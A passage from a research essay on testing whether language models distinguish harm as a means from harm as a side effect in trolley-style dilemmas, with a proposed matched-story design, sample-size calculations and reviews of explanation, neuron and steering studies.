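Agreement with people on the original dilemmas didn't guarantee similar reactions to the changes. OpenHermes, a small model, matched people's answers to only 35% of the original dilemmas, compared with 65% for GPT-4o-mini. But its reactions to stated benefits and vivid suffering followed people's more closely, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.61 versus 0.40 and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The survey covered only 20 scenarios, so these correlations are imprecise. Still, a model could agree with people about a new story in which harm is a means, without sharing their tendency to judge such harm more harshly than a side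 effect.

Sauter and Schirmer mention Greene and colleagues' work on how directly an agent acts, but they didn't vary directness or whether the harm was a means or a side effect. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have isolated either distinction in medical, military or software dilemmas.

### A story with the same words

A better test would use a new story in which swapping two objects changes the causal role of the harm. Here is one version:

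> Five workers are stuck in a tunnel that is filling with water. They will drown unless a gate closes, and it closes only if something heavy hits a steel plate in the concrete floor of a shaft. Ilan is on a ledge high above the floor, next to a crate that weighs as much as he does. A bar behind them runs the whole length of the ledge, so it can't move one without the other. Mara is behind the bar. She is too light to close the gate herself, and there is no time to warn Ilan. If the bar moves forward, Ilan and the crate will fall. The crate will hit the plate and Ilan will hit the concrete. The gate will close, Ilan will die and the five workers will live. If the bar stays where it is, Ilan will live and the five workers will die. Mara can move the bar with her arms. Is it morally permissible for her to do this?

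In this version, Ilan's death is a side effect because the crate closes the gate. To make the harm a means, the researcher changes one sentence to "Ilan will hit the plate and the crate will hit the concrete." The impact that kills him now also closes the gate. To remove personal force, the researcher changes "with her arms" to "with a motor".

| | Mara uses a motor | Mara uses her arms |
|---|---|---|
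| The crate hits the plate | Side effect, no force | Side effect, force |
| Ilan hits the plate | Means, no force | Means, force |

In every version, one person dies and five live. The same bar moves the same man, Ilan, off the same ledge, so the agent always moves a person rather than a threat. The means and side-effect versions contain exactly the same words in a different order. Nothing in the story labels the harm as a means, and words such as "push" and "sacrifice" don't appear. Half the prompts should mention Ilan's landing before the crate's, in case the order affects the model's answer.

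The researcher should also ask, in a separate conversation, whether moving the bar would have saved the workers if Ilan had not been on the ledge. The right answer is yes when the crate hits the plate and no when Ilan does. In another control, a second crate replaces Ilan. Moving the bar then hurts nobody, so a model should approve of it whether Mara uses her arms or a motor.

The order of "yes" and "no" should vary across requests while the rest of the question stays the same. Sauter and Schirmer's design is a useful model. They combined three question formats with two answer orders and asked each combination ten times, for 60 answers per scenario.

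People need to judge the same four versions, because the earlier experiments don't predict exactly how they would respond. For example, Mara knowingly moves Ilan in the side-effect version with force, and people might rate this like the collision case, or lower, as they did when the agent deliberately pushed the victim aside. Each person should see only one version. About 100 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a force effect of 0.40 standard deviations. Detecting an interaction of the same size would take about 200 per version, or 800 people in all.

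A single story isn't enough, however many times a model answers it. Suppose the means effect varies between stories with a standard deviation of τ. With K stories and n requests per version of each story, the standard error of the average effect is about

√(τ² / K + 2p(1 − p) / (Kn)),

where p is the acceptance rate. If τ is 15 percentage points and p is 50%, asking about one story 1,000 times per version gives a standard error of 15.2 points. Spreading the same number of requests over 20 stories, with 50 per version of each, reduces it to 4.0 points. The margin of error then shrinks from about 30 points to 8.

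The other stories could use the same structure in different settings. On a ship, a winch might drop a sailor and an anchor, and either the sailor or the anchor hits the valve that puts out a fire. A language model could draft these stories, but a person should check in each pair whether the rescue would still succeed without the victim. The researchers should keep the stories private until they finish testing, because later models may be trained on anything published.

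The question about Ilan's absence would help explain the results. If a model answers it correctly and accepts the means version less often, that would be good evidence that it identifies the causal role and that this affects its judgment. If it answers correctly but accepts both versions equally often, it identifies the difference but gives it little or no weight, unless its acceptance rate is so close to 0% or 100% that an effect could not show. If it answers incorrectly and judges both versions alike, it has probably failed to identify the difference. If it answers incorrectly but still judges them differently, the researcher should check the wording for an unintended clue.

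## Do models' explanations and internal activity follow the distinctions?

Models often say they reject the footbridge push because it uses a person as a means. Nobody seems to have checked whether any model applies this principle in both the loop case and the remote-push case. In Madur's test, four models objected to the push as intentional killing or as killing someone as a means, but two of them accepted the loop. Research on models' internal activity can't settle the question yet, because it has looked at moral language in general but not at either distinction.

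### Testing a stated principle

An explanation that fits a model's footbridge verdict is weak evidence of how the model reached it, because several principles fit equally well. A better test is whether the stated principle also predicts the model's verdicts in cases where rival principles imply different verdicts.

| Stated principle | Switch | Loop with object | Loop | Remote push | Footbridge | Collision |
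|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never kill someone as a means | No objection | No objection | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | No objection |
| Never kill with personal force | No objection | No objection | No objection | No objection | Forbids | Forbids |
| Never use personal force to kill someone as a means | No objection | No objection | No objection | No objection | Forbids | No objection |
| Never actively kill anyone | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
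| Choose the fewest deaths | Requires | Requires | Requires | Requires | Requires | Requires |

The first three principles imply the same verdicts in the switch and footbridge cases, so a model's verdicts on those two cases can't show which of the three it is following.

If a model says that the push is wrong because it uses the man as a mere means, that reason does not apply to the switch case, the loop with the heavy object or the collision. The model could still refuse to act in those cases, but it would need another reason.

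In the ordinary loop case, the model should reject turning the trolley or explain why doing so isn't using the person. Kamm's defence of turning is one such explanation, but it doesn't extend to the remote push. A model that rejects the push but accepts the trapdoor is probably influenced by a factor its principle leaves out, such as personal force.

Whether a model's verdicts fit its stated principle depends on how strict the principle is. DeepSeek-V3.1 told Madur that using a person merely as a means is wrong whatever the consequences. Another model might treat it as a serious objection that saving five people can outweigh. That model could consistently accept the trapdoor and reject the push if it also objected to bodily force, but its acceptance should still be lower for the loop than for the loop with the object. A researcher should ask how strict the principle is before looking at the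 verdicts, because otherwise almost any pattern of answers can be made to fit.

Researchers should also ask for verdicts and principles in separate conversations, because whichever answer the model gives first may shift the second to match it.

It would also help to ask models whether each act uses the person as a means. Models can describe the same act in incompatible ways, so they could state the same rule every time and still reach either verdict. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) translates models' answers into logical formulas and looks for contradictions between answers to different prompts about the same scenario. In a scenario about choosing between a preventive clinic and a pediatric wing, one answer described putting the wing's patients first as disregarding the inherent value of human life, and another described it as respecting the dignity of the children and their families.

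Failing to state the principle would prove little, since most people who judge harm as a means more harshly can't explain why.

### What models say about the lever and the push

In January 2025, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Six Large Language Models*, put the switch and footbridge cases to six systems and asked them to explain their choices. One of the six, Perplexity, is a search service that draws on several companies' models. The systems tended to hesitate and chose only when pressed. Mistral 7B declined to choose in either case. The other five all endorsed pulling the lever:

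| System | Reason for pulling the lever | Push? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Minimizes total harm | No | It is wrong to intentionally take an innocent person's life |
| LLaMA 3.1 | Minimizes harm | No | One should not actively cause harm or kill someone |
| Perplexity | Minimizes overall harm | No | It would be an intentional killing of an innocent person |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Minimizes net harm and suffering | No | It takes a life "personally and violently" and as an instrument |
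| Gemini | Maximizes overall well-being | Yes | A language model can't replicate the emotional and moral weight of the decision |

As in Madur's later test, the reasons for pulling the lever are all about outcomes and would support the push just as well. LLaMA's reason against the push would also rule out pulling the lever, since that actively kills someone too, so LLaMA can't have applied it to both cases. GPT-4o and Perplexity object to the push as intentional killing. That objection should extend to the remote push, but whether it applies to the loop depends on whether the agent there intends the person to be hit.

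Only Claude mentioned using the victim in its reason, and it also mentioned violence. It contrasted the push with "the impersonal lever case" too. Claude therefore appealed to both distinctions, or something close to them, without indicating which matters more. The remote push would separate the two, but Neuman and colleagues didn't include that case or the loop, so there are no verdicts on either to compare with the models' explanations.

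The systems may also have taken their explanations from existing writing on the dilemmas. Every system recognized the dilemmas and cited the literature, and the researchers compare talking with the systems to talking with an advanced graduate student in moral philosophy. The researchers also report that the systems rarely changed their positions when challenged, but memorized answers would be stable too.

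### Reasons before and after the decision

The reasons a model gives depend partly on whether it gives them before or after choosing. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) tested 85 models on 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes will kill one of two people or groups. The models reasoned before deciding in one condition and explained their decision afterward in the other.

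Another language model sorted the reasons under 16 labels. Eight concern outcomes, such as saving the most lives, and the rest concern duties or rules, such as treating everyone as equals or protecting the vulnerable. None is about using someone as a means, so the study can't measure how often models appeal to that idea. Models also have little reason to appeal to it in these dilemmas, because the car doesn't need to hit one group to spare the other.

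The main measure is the share of reasons about outcomes minus the share about duties. The percentages below are based on the assumption that every reason is about either outcomes or duties.

| | Difference | Outcomes | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons given before the decision | 0.052 | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| Reasons given after the decision | 0.230 | 61.5% | 38.5% |

The paper's abstract describes reasoning before the decision as favoring duties, but on this average the reasoning is split almost evenly between duties and outcomes, leaning slightly towards outcomes. The clearer result is that models appeal to outcomes more often when they explain a decision afterwards.

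Models appealed to duties more when they reasoned before deciding, but they also favored the larger group more. On a scale from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger), they averaged 0.792 when they reasoned first and 0.641 when they decided first. This may be partly because a duty to treat everyone as equals can itself favor saving more people. Models that appealed to equality more often also tended to save the larger group more often. A researcher therefore needs to know which duty a model appeals to in order to predict its verdict.

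Reasons given before the decision also correlated more strongly with the models' choices than reasons given afterwards. Samway and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that the reasons caused the choices. The correlation is still a good argument for asking a model to reason before it judges a loop or a remote push. Neuman and colleagues asked for explanations after the choice, so their explanations are a less promising guide to what produced the verdicts.

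### Neurons on the lever and footbridge prompts

Neuman and colleagues ended their paper by asking which parts of a model become active when it reads a trolley problem. All three then joined a project on this question. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examined one small model from Meta with a tool made by Transluce, which develops software for inspecting the internal activity of language models.

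A neuron in such a model is a unit that produces a number for each token the model processes. To describe a neuron, Transluce's software collects the passages that activate it most strongly, has a language model propose descriptions, and keeps the description that best predicts the neuron's activity. It then groups active neurons with similar descriptions into clusters and gives each cluster a title. Dasdan and colleagues counted a cluster as moral if its title contained a word from a list that includes "moral", "harm", "safety" and "rights".

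| | Lever | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons listed in all clusters | 5,848 | 4,964 |
| Neurons listed in moral clusters | 737 | 668 |
| Moral share | 12.60% | 13.46% |

The largest clusters also covered similar subjects for the two prompts. For the lever prompt, these were medicine and science, trains, mathematics, law and the Bible. The largest moral cluster ranked eighth in size.

These similarities don't show that the model treats the two cases alike, because the word list can't distinguish a neuron that responds to using a person as a means from one that responds to moral language in general. The list could also miss a neuron that tracks what stops the trolley, because that neuron's description might be about physics or trains.

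Two neurons illustrate the difficulty. One, whose description mentions ethical dilemmas, utilitarianism and saving people, was among the ten most active on the lever prompt, the footbridge prompt and all 31 other trolley prompts in the study. It seems to respond to this type of story, whatever the details. Another responds to phrases such as "if you pull this lever" and "the trigger is pulled", so it could distinguish the lever from the push by vocabulary alone.

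The 0.86-point gap between the two shares is also too small to interpret, because the researchers kept only one run of each prompt for this measure. The model's answers vary from run to run, and the tool records activity while the model writes its answer as well as while it reads the prompt, so the shares can vary too. The same lever wording happens to appear in another set of prompts, where the moral share was 11.38%. That is 1.22 points lower than in the first run, a larger difference than the one between the lever and the footbridge.

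If those two runs are typical, the standard deviation between runs is about 1.22 / √2 = 0.86 points. A study would then need about 17 runs of each prompt for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 0.86 points. An estimate from two runs is very rough, so the number of runs needed could be much higher or lower. Even a reliable gap would combine the effects of causal role, personal force and wording, as the gap in acceptance rates does.

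The study also can't link the neurons to the verdicts, because Dasdan and colleagues classified the model's recommendations for the 31 other trolley prompts but not for the footbridge. Fifteen of those prompts vary how the agent redirects the trolley, for example with a button, a crowbar or a bribe. The moral share ranged from 10.78% when the agent manipulates the signal lights to 18.32% when the agent deceives the conductor. These variants weren't designed to change the causal role of the death or add personal force against the victim.

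### Probes and interventions

Researchers can look for either distinction inside a model more directly, using probes or interventions. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from the model's internal activity, such as whether the harm in a story is a means. If it succeeds on new stories, the information is present, but the model may not use it when judging. An intervention alters the activity to test whether the verdict changes. No published study appears to have used either method to examine the means/side-effect distinction or personal force.

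The closest studies intervene on broader moral concepts. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a method called steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's activity at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activity and v is a direction associated with a moral concern such as care or fairness. α sets how strongly the researchers push the model in that direction, or away from it if α is negative. Steering along these directions changed the models' answers. Sauter and Schirmer also shifted models' choices by steering along one direction for consequences and another for personal relationships.

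Steering a model along a direction can change its answers even if the direction doesn't represent the concept it is named after. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) built separate directions for act utilitarianism and for Kantian deontology, which judges acts by rules, in three models with seven to nine billion parameters. The two directions were interchangeable, even though the theories often imply opposite choices. A direction labeled "harm as a means" could also fail to be specific to that concept.

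Matched stories like the one about Ilan and the crate would make a more specific test possible. A researcher could define

v(means) = average h for means versions − average h for side-effect versions,

measuring the activity at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Because the two versions share the same words, vocabulary alone can't produce the difference. The researcher would then add this direction while the model judges side-effect versions of stories that played no part in building it. If the direction captures causal role and the model's verdicts depend on it, acceptance should fall. Subtracting it from means versions should make acceptance rise.

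Steering should change little in the control story with two crates. The researcher should also try random directions of the same size and a force direction built from the versions with arms and a motor. If any of these lowered acceptance of the side-effect versions as much as v(means) did, the effect would not be specific to harm as a means.
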